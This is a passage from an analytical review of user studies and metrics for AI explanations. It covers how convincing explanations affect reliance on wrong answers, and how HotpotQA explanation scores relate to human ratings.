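QED explanations helped raters catch 5.4 percentage points more of the wrong answers, and the evidence of an improvement was clear in a statistical model that allowed for differences between raters and questions. The evidence for highlighting the sentence alone was weaker. Even with the full explanation, raters accepted half of the wrong answers, although Lamm and colleagues had told them that the system was wrong about half the time. Lamm and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult wrong answers that a strong system had given with confidence. One gave the number of people over 65 in reply to a question about people over 50.

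*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had people answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with help from an AI system. LSAT questions include the text that the reasoning depends on, so readers can check an explanation against it. When participants saw only the AI's prediction, they agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and recovered from 27.5% of its wrong ones. When they also saw explanations written by a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%.

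*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that connect a chatbot's claims about data to the steps and results of its analysis. With the citations, people rated correct claims as more accurate than they did with no explanation, and incorrect claims as less accurate than they did with no explanation or with the computer code. The citations let people check a claim, whereas a written argument for it might only have made it more convincing.

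*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking experiment that made it very easy for 208 people to check an AI system's verdicts. Each person saw eight claims, the system's verdict on each, and two pieces of evidence that they could open on the same page. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some also saw a written explanation, which always agreed with the verdict, even when the verdict was wrong.

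People who saw the verdict and the system's certainty but no explanation relied on 35.5% of the wrong verdicts. Those who also saw an explanation of the verdict relied on 39.5%, and those who saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty relied on 32.1%. The differences were not statistically significant, so consistent explanations did not clearly mislead people who could see the evidence. However, with about 70 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a 4-point increase.

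Written explanations had a clearer effect on how much people checked. Participants were more likely to open all the evidence without an explanation (83%) than with one (55–57%). Some said the explanations helped them spot errors in the system's logic, but others may have relied on the explanation instead of the evidence. That would be a problem when reaching the evidence takes more effort than a click on the same page.

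### When readers cannot check them

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta suggested an answer, which was wrong half the time. GPT-4o wrote Theta's explanations, including convincing ones for the wrong answers. Participants could not search the web, but some of Theta's responses included links to sources.

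Each person saw eight responses, one for every combination of a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without sources. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta, in percent:

| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2 | 78.2 | 73.4 | 79.9 |
| Wrong | 78.2 | 82.8 | 68.2 | 76.9 |

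Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6. Agreement with wrong answers was already higher because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

Some explanations did not support their answers. Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, three contained statements that could not all be true. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. A reader can see that these figures make Brazil's share about half, without knowing whether either figure is right.

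People were most likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation was consistent. They agreed with 83.3% of these answers, compared with 69.7% of wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 73.2% of those with no explanation. The last figure is an average over responses with and without sources. The three inconsistent explanations each belonged to a different question, so part of the difference could come from the questions themselves.

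Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, removed that weakness in a follow-up presented at a conference in 2026. They used the same questions but prepared four responses to each, covering every combination of right or wrong and consistent or inconsistent. All the responses had explanations but no sources. The 604 participants agreed with 85.2% of the consistent responses and 62.3% of the inconsistent ones. Agreement did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, which suggests that people who can't check the facts rely heavily on whether the explanation is consistent.

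Noticing inconsistencies may not have made people more accurate. The paper's main text lists accuracy among the things that consistency affected, but its appendix reports no reliable effect. No overall effect would be expected from the design, because half of the inconsistent responses were right. People who distrusted all of them would have gained accuracy on the wrong answers and lost about as much on the right ones. Distrust should help more often with real systems, since most answers with insufficient traces in Chu and colleagues' study were wrong.

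The study aimed mainly to test how videos about language models affect people's beliefs. People who had watched a video presenting the models as machines agreed with inconsistent responses least often, 57.1% of the time. They agreed with consistent responses 87.3% of the time, so the video seems to have made them more alert to contradictions without making them more suspicious of consistent explanations.

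Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose readers who could follow an explanation but probably not verify it. They gave high-school graduates physics, chemistry and maths problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each of five conditions had 25 people, who judged four right answers and four wrong ones. The percentages they accepted were:

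| Shown with the answer | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The table does not support this for traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points but left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, or about four judgements, since each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers.

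Palod and colleagues also report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest (47.3%) when people saw no explanation and lowest (40.9%) when they saw arguments on both sides. Even people who said they could not solve a problem judged the answer correctly more often with a trace (58.9%) than without one (46.7%). The traces may have contained clues, such as signs of confusion, that they could use without being able to check the science.

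This study better supports the idea that a convincing trace can mislead. When people said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of answers but judged only 55.8% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. However, the traces people found helpful may have accompanied different problems, so this does not show that being convinced caused the mistakes.

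None of these experiments varies both whether an explanation supports a wrong answer and whether readers can check its premises, so the contrast between checkable and uncheckable explanations rests largely on comparing studies with different questions and participants. Kim and colleagues came closest to a direct test by combining explanations with sources. They found no evidence that sources reduced the harm from explanations. Adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by 8.7 points with sources and 4.6 points without them, but the difference between these effects was not significant.

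Participants could check answers by clicking source links, but 189 of the 308 never clicked one. When the answer they saw was wrong and sources were available, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. People chose whether to click, so some of that difference may reflect who they were or how doubtful they already felt.

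## How the scores compare with people's ratings of explanations

The 2020 user study compared only three systems, too few to show whether any automatic score predicts how people respond to explanations. Schuff and colleagues followed up in 2022 with a larger study of systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard. This time they mainly collected ratings, which are easy to gather but measure what people think of an explanation rather than how much it helps them.

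### The leaderboard study

Schuff and colleagues had permission from the teams behind 24 leaderboard entries to use their systems' outputs on the hidden test set, and they chose ten of these systems. Nine ranked between 3rd and 65th. The tenth, DecompRC, had no rank because the leaderboard gives only its answer scores. The researchers also included the five artificial systems they had built from the annotations.

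They recruited 75 US workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw outputs from a single system, on 25 questions drawn from a pool of 100, so every system got 125 sets of ratings from five people. For each question, workers marked the answer correct or incorrect, then rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 7:

- Utility: "The explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct."
- Consistency: "The explanation helps me to understand how the model came up with its answer."

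The researchers asked workers to use only the system's explanation and not search the web. At the end, each worker answered four questions about the system's usability and one about mental effort. The four usability answers give a score out of 100. The researchers also recorded how long each question took.

Despite its name, the consistency item measures whether a reader can see how the system reached its answer, not whether the explanation supports that answer. Suppose the Ghanzi system had answered 117,910 km² and displayed the same two sentences. A reader could see that it had mistaken the area of the town for the area of the desert, and could reasonably give it a 7, even though the explanation would not support the answer. One worker commented, "I see why the model thought it", but complained that the explanation gave no useful information.

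The item is closer to a question about faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against asking people to judge. Workers saw only the output, so they could report whether they had a believable account of the model, but not whether it was true.

### Ratings of the artificial systems

The artificial systems are useful test cases because their faults are known. Workers gave them these average ratings:

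| Answers | Displayed facts | Consistency | Utility | Answer correct | Usability | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Reference | 6.1 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 83.3 | 41.4 |
| Correct | All | 5.0 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 85.8 | 75.4 |
| Correct | Random | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 15.8 | 43.8 |
| Random | Reference | 2.1 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 44.4 |
| Random | Random | 2.4 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 23.3 | 48.7 |

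When random answers were paired with the reference facts, workers rated the explanations 2.1 for consistency but 5.4 for utility. The facts helped them see that the answer was wrong, though not where it came from. The same five workers answered both questions about the same outputs, so differences between workers cannot explain the gap.

Utility ratings do not measure whether an explanation supports its answer, because an explanation that contradicts a wrong answer can be very useful to someone deciding whether to believe that answer.

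The ratings of answer correctness show how much the facts changed people's decisions. The paper gives the scale as 0 to 2, but the random answers averaged 1.0 and the reference answers 2.0, so the scale probably ran from 1 for incorrect to 2 for correct. (Two of the submitted systems average 0.9, perhaps because their ratings were recorded as 0 or 1 instead.) If the scale did run from 1 to 2, workers rejected practically all the random answers, even when the facts were random too. Workers found the reference facts helpful, but a random stretch of text is easy to reject without them, and real systems usually make more believable mistakes.

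The choice of facts made more difference for correct answers. Workers accepted nearly all of them with the reference facts, about 80% with all the facts and about 70% with random facts.

Displaying every sentence does not reduce LocA, but it lowered the consistency rating from 6.1 to 5.0 and nearly doubled the time per question. The full display averages 924 words, so workers who spent 75 seconds on it must have skimmed. The ratings therefore reflect the difficulty of using a long explanation, which LocA does not measure.

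Workers nevertheless gave the full display a slightly higher usability score than the reference facts. Schuff and colleagues take this as a sign that HotpotQA's assumptions about users' needs did not match the needs of these workers. The 2.5-point difference is too small to support that conclusion. Each usability score combines five workers' answers to four seven-point questions, so one worker answering one question three points higher would account for the whole difference.

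### Correlations between scores and ratings

Schuff and colleagues measured agreement between scores and ratings with Kendall's τ. It compares every pair of items and counts how often the two measures put the pair in the same order. Without ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Most of the correlations in the study were below 0.5, although joint F1 had a moderate correlation with people's ratings of consistency.

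Earlier studies of free-text explanations had also found weak correlations between automatic scores and human ratings. According to Schuff and colleagues, Kayser and colleagues (2021) compared ten automatic scores with human ratings on three datasets of questions about images, and the best score had an average correlation of 0.29 with the ratings. Clinciu and colleagues (2021) tested 11 scores on explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on each other. The best score had a correlation of 0.39 with human ratings, while human ratings of clarity and informativeness had a correlation of 0.82 with each other.

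Those two studies used Spearman correlations, which are usually larger than Kendall's τ for the same data. They also scored free text, where a good explanation can use different words from the reference. HotpotQA systems select from a fixed list of sentences, which should make comparison with a reference easier. The leaderboard study's correlation of just under 0.5 is therefore somewhat stronger than the earlier results, but it still leaves much of the variation in ratings unexplained.

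Part of the weakness comes from disagreement between the workers who rated the explanations. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.42 for answer correctness, 0.33 for consistency and 0.30 for utility. Schuff and colleagues say they wanted to capture subjective opinions, including their variation, rather than produce clean labels. That is a fair reason to keep the disagreements, but an average of five opinions is still uncertain. Consistency ratings had a standard deviation of 2.13 points. If most of that came from differences between workers, a five-person average would have a standard error of almost a point (2.13 / √5 ≈ 0.95).

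The completion times suggest that the groups of workers differed. Workers who saw explanations from a system called IRC, averaging only 70 words, took 118 seconds per question, while those who saw all 924 words took 75 seconds.

The submitted systems also received very similar ratings. Eight of the ten averaged between 5.8 and 6.3 for consistency, compared with 6.1 for the reference facts. Five averaged 6.3 for utility, slightly above the reference facts. If workers rate nearly all the systems as good, a score can hardly predict which ones they will prefer.

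### Why S2G-large's LocA is probably wrong

One submitted system, S2G-large, has an answer F1 of 0.80 and an explanation F1 of 0.88, but its LocA is 0.12. If every answer counts as either inside or outside the explanation, this means only about 21% of its answers appeared in the sentences it displayed.

Its other scores rule this out. On HotpotQA's leaderboard, S2G-large has a joint exact match of 45.80%, so on nearly half the questions both its answer and its complete set of facts matched the reference. The reference facts have a LocA of 0.998, which means they almost always contain the reference answer. At least 45% of S2G-large's answers must therefore have been in its explanations. Even if all its other answers were outside its explanations, its LocA should have been at least 0.458 / (2 − 0.458), or about 0.30. Leaving out yes/no questions would lower that minimum only to about 0.27.

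The likely cause is a difference in formatting. HotpotQA's scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, converts answers to lower case before comparing them, so a system that outputs "kalahari desert" gets full credit when the reference is "Kalahari Desert". But if the LocA check was case-sensitive, it would have missed that answer in the displayed sentences. Two related entries, S2G-base and S2G+, also have a LocA between 0.12 and 0.13 despite differing in accuracy, which would fit if all three used the same output format.

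Such a low figure is also surprising given how a closely related system works. *Graph-free Multi-hop Reading Comprehension* (Wu, Zhang and Zhao, 2021) describes a version of S2G that first selects evidence sentences and then masks the other text while it looks for the answer. S2G-large may not have had this masking, which the leaderboard first names in a later entry, from July 2021.

The workers did not notice any disconnect either. They gave S2G-large 6.1 for consistency, the same as the reference facts.

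Schuff and colleagues use S2G-large as their main example of rankings that conflict. Among the ranked systems it comes fourth by joint F1, third by usability and last by LocA. The low place on LocA is probably an artefact. (DecompRC's LocA of 0.125 may be another, but the leaderboard has no joint exact match for it, so the same check isn't possible.)

One such error matters a lot with so few systems. The table gives Kendall's τ between each score and the consistency rating, calculated from the published averages for each system and adjusted for ties:

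| Systems included | Joint F1 | LocA |
|---|---|---|
| Ten submitted systems | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| The same, without S2G-large | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| All fifteen systems | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| All except S2G-large | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Without S2G-large, the two scores match people's ratings of the submitted systems about equally well. The difference between 0.44 and 0.49 is too small to be meaningful, because correlations between unrelated rankings of ten systems vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25.

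Including the artificial systems favours joint F1, because both joint F1 and the workers penalised showing all the facts. It also makes the task easier, since almost any sensible score separates a real system from one that outputs random text. On the harder task of ranking the submitted systems by utility, joint F1 has a τ of only 0.08.

### The factor analysis

Schuff and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that would account for the correlations among many measures. They tried 14 methods of choosing the number of factors. Four methods agreed on four factors, more than agreed on any other number. A measure's loading is its correlation with a factor. The 20 measures fell into these groups:

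| Factor | Automatic scores | Measures from people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four answer scores (0.97–0.98) | Answer correctness (0.80) |
| 2 | Four supporting-fact scores (0.82–0.97), joint exact match (0.58), joint F1 (0.55) | None |
| 3 | Joint recall (0.64), LocA (0.56), joint precision (0.53) | Consistency (0.79), usability (0.74), utility (0.63), completion time (0.24) |
| 4 | Number of words (0.95), number of facts (0.95) | None |

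The answer scores share a factor with people's ratings of correctness, so they seem to measure roughly what they should. LocA, joint recall and joint precision share a factor with all three ratings of the explanation or system. Joint F1 doesn't share a factor with any human rating, and the researchers suggest that the other three scores capture perceived quality better.

This is odd, because both components of joint F1, joint precision and joint recall, are grouped with the ratings. The published table lists each measure under only one factor, so joint F1 may load almost as highly on the ratings factor as on the supporting-fact factor, where its loading is 0.55. A loading of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of a measure's variance (0.55²), so a second factor could account for nearly as much. The system averages also don't show that LocA follows the consistency ratings better than joint F1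 does.

The paper does not state what counted as one observation in the factor analysis. If each observation was a system, there were 15 observations of 20 measures, too few for a stable result. The correlations in the paper's appendix are "per HIT", Amazon's term for a task that a worker accepts, which suggests one observation per worker. That would give 75 observations, but they would not be independent, because five workers saw each system.

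If the analysis included the artificial systems, some of the factor structure may also come from how the researchers built them. The researchers varied answers and facts separately, which would tend to put answer scores and fact scores on different factors. The length factor could come almost entirely from the system that displayed 924 words, since the others averaged between 33 and 70.

There may still be a real link between LocA and the ratings, but the analysis should not be used to choose a leaderboard's score. It also does not show which score best measures any one quality, because consistency, utility and usability all load on the same factor, even though people can rate consistency and utility very differently, as the artificial systems show.

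### Did joint F1 become less valid over time?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Teams competing on a leaderboard might find ways to raise their scores that do nothing for users, and the scores would then no longer indicate the qualities they once did.

Schuff and colleagues calculated the correlation between joint F1 and human ratings for systems submitted within the same 12 months, then moved that window forward. The correlations fell from moderately positive to lower and even negative values. Schuff and colleagues interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

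The submission dates on HotpotQA's leaderboard show how little data each window contains. The table puts the ten systems in order of submission, with joint F1 and the consistency rating from the study:

| System | Submitted | Joint F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecompRC | February 2019 | 0.45 | 5.0 |
| GRN | March 2019 | 0.58 | 5.4 |
| SAE | August 2019 | 0.63 | 5.9 |
| HGN | September 2019 | 0.71 | 6.3 |
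| Longformer | May 2020 | 0.73 | 5.9 |
| IRC | June 2020 | 0.59 | 6.0 |
| AMGN | November 2020 | 0.74 | 5.8 |
| S2G-large | January 2021 | 0.72 | 6.1 |
| Text-CAN | February 2021 | 0.66 | 6.0 |
| FE2H on ALBERT | January 2022 | 0.77 | 6.3 |

No 12-month window contains more than five of the systems. For the four systems from 2019, joint F1 and consistency produce the same ranking, so τ is 1. For the five submitted between May 2020 and February 2021, τ is −0.53. However, the ratings of those five systems differ by at most 0.3 points, which is far too little for five workers per system to measure reliably, so their order could easily change with other workers.

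The decline could therefore happen without anyone gaming the score. The 2019 systems ranged from fairly poor to very good, and both joint F1 and the workers' ratings reflected the differences. By 2020 most systems were good enough that workers rated them about as highly as the reference, and a correlation over such a narrow range tends to be weak.

More specifically, if Goodhart's law applies, later systems should have worse ratings than earlier ones with the same joint F1. The ratings don't consistently follow this pattern. IRC came more than a year after GRN and had about the same joint F1, but workers rated it higher (6.0 compared with 5.4). S2G-large had about the same joint F1 as HGN and a slightly lower rating (6.1 compared with 6.3). The most recent system, FE2H on ALBERT, has the highest joint F1 and usability score of the ten and ties for the highest consistency rating.

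There is also no earlier period for comparison. Yang and colleagues introduced joint F1 with the dataset, so teams probably had a reason to optimise it from the start. Over-optimisation may still have happened on HotpotQA, but a convincing test would need many more systems with similar scores from different years, and more people rating each system.

### Newer scores and model judges

Researchers have since proposed explanation scores that depend on a language model. These scores also need to be checked against people's ratings, because an explanation can score high by the designers' definition of quality when readers don't find it useful.

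Admoni and colleagues compare the words that influenced an answer with those that influenced its explanation. They report that one version of their score separates high-quality explanations from low-quality ones better than another version does, because its values differ more clearly between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked explanations for each question. But the score itself determines those ranks, so the result shows only that the score spreads explanations out, which is useful for training. Human ratings are needed to show that people would also prefer the top-ranked explanations.

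Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, train a model to decide whether a document supports a claim and to explain its verdict. During reinforcement learning, they give the explanation to a weaker, "novice" model along with the document and the claim. The explanation earns 1 point if the novice then gives the correct verdict and 0 if it does not. The total reward is

R = R_pred + R_exp + R_format,

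where R_pred is 1 for a correct verdict, R_exp is the novice's result and R_format is 1 for a properly formatted response.

This reward is closer to the utility rating than to consistency. R_exp is 1 if the explanation leads the novice to the right verdict, even when the model's own verdict is wrong. Similarly, workers gave correct facts a utility rating of 5.4 when they appeared beside a random answer. If the explanation supports the wrong verdict and convinces the novice, R_exp is 0. A correctly formatted response gets 2 points in total if only its verdict is right or only its explanation leads the novice to the right verdict.

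The novice can also read the document, so it may reach the right verdict without the explanation. When selecting examples for the earlier stage of training, Si and colleagues compare the model's confidence in the correct verdict with and without the explanation, and keep only explanations that raise it. The reward doesn't include this comparison, so an explanation can receive it without helping the novice.

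Model judges can match human labels very closely when the question is narrow. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Chu and colleagues' annotators on more than 99% of closure labels, which record whether a trace establishes its answer. But a judge could get every label right and still not predict whether readers would find the trace helpful, since readers also care about length, clarity and whether they can spot a mistake. In the leaderboard study, showing all the facts supported the correct answers as well as showing the reference facts did, but people rated it lower.

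### Checking scores against people regularly

Schuff and colleagues recommend validating each automatic score against human data before relying on it, and repeating the check as new systems appear. The human data could be ratings, completion times, eye movements or how well people perform a task with the system's help. A new leaderboard has too few systems to validate a score, so they accept an initial "grace period" in which everyone has to assume the score is reasonable. They also suggest checking again when the intended users change, because a score that works for high-school students may not work for researchers.

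People's ratings alone are not enough to validate a score. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2020) in which people rated one decision-support system as more helpful and trustworthy but performed significantly better with another. Developers who rely on a score validated only against ratings could therefore favour explanations that people like but that do not help them.

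The main obstacle is the cost of paying enough workers. Suppose different workers' average ratings of the same system have a standard deviation of one point. A study like this one would then need about 175 workers per system, rather than the five it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points between two systems at the usual 5% significance level. It would need fewer if the same workers rated several systems, because a generous or harsh rater would then affect every system's ratings. But the workers would have to see different questions for each system, or they might remember the answers.

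The wording of the questions also matters. To measure consistency as support, a study could ask raters which answer the explanation supports, as Ovalle and colleagues did with their annotators. Ratings of whether they understand the model would be a separate result. One worker in the leaderboard study wrote that "My default answer is incorrect", meaning that they rejected an answer until the system proved it. Others may trust the system by default, so telling raters what to do when they are unsure would make the correctness ratings easier to compare.

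### Pareto-front leaderboards

Schuff and colleagues also propose ranking systems on several measures without combining them into one score. In their method, one system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The systems that no other system dominates form the first Pareto front and share first place. Removing them and repeating the process gives the second front, and so on.

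Ranking by fronts means nobody has to decide how many points of usability are worth a point of consistency. A team also cannot remove a rival from the first front by improving one measure at the expense of the others, though it might overtake the rival that way if the leaderboard used a single score.

The method gives odd results, however, when applied to the leaderboard study with six measures from people: usability, mental effort, utility, answer correctness, consistency and completion time. Eight of the fifteen systems share first place, including the artificial system that gives random answers with the reference facts. Its usability score is only 20.8 out of 100, but people could reject its answers quickly and with little effort. No other system does at least as well on both time and effort, so none dominates it.

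IRC, 63rd on the official leaderboard at the time, is also among the winners. HGN equals or beats it on all six measures as published, so IRC can only have avoided being dominated because its utility rating was higher by less than 0.1 before both were rounded to 6.3. IRC cannot dominate any other system, because people took longer with it than with any other, although Schuff and colleagues write that its combination of strengths dominates the systems in lower ranks.

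The ranking by automatic scores looks more sensible at the top, where only the reference answers and facts are on the first front. But random answers with reference facts share the second front with FE2H on ALBERT, because the reference facts get perfect supporting-fact scores.

The researchers acknowledge that with many measures and few systems, nearly every system is best at something, so the ranking puts almost all of them in a single front. They advise adding measures only as the number of systems grows. They also acknowledge that a team can reach the first front by optimising just one measure, and they consider a system more impressive if it creates a new front by dominating the previous winners.

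A leaderboard could avoid the oddest results by setting a minimum answer accuracy and ignoring differences smaller than the margin of error in the ratings. With only five raters per system, that would probably leave most submitted systems tied.
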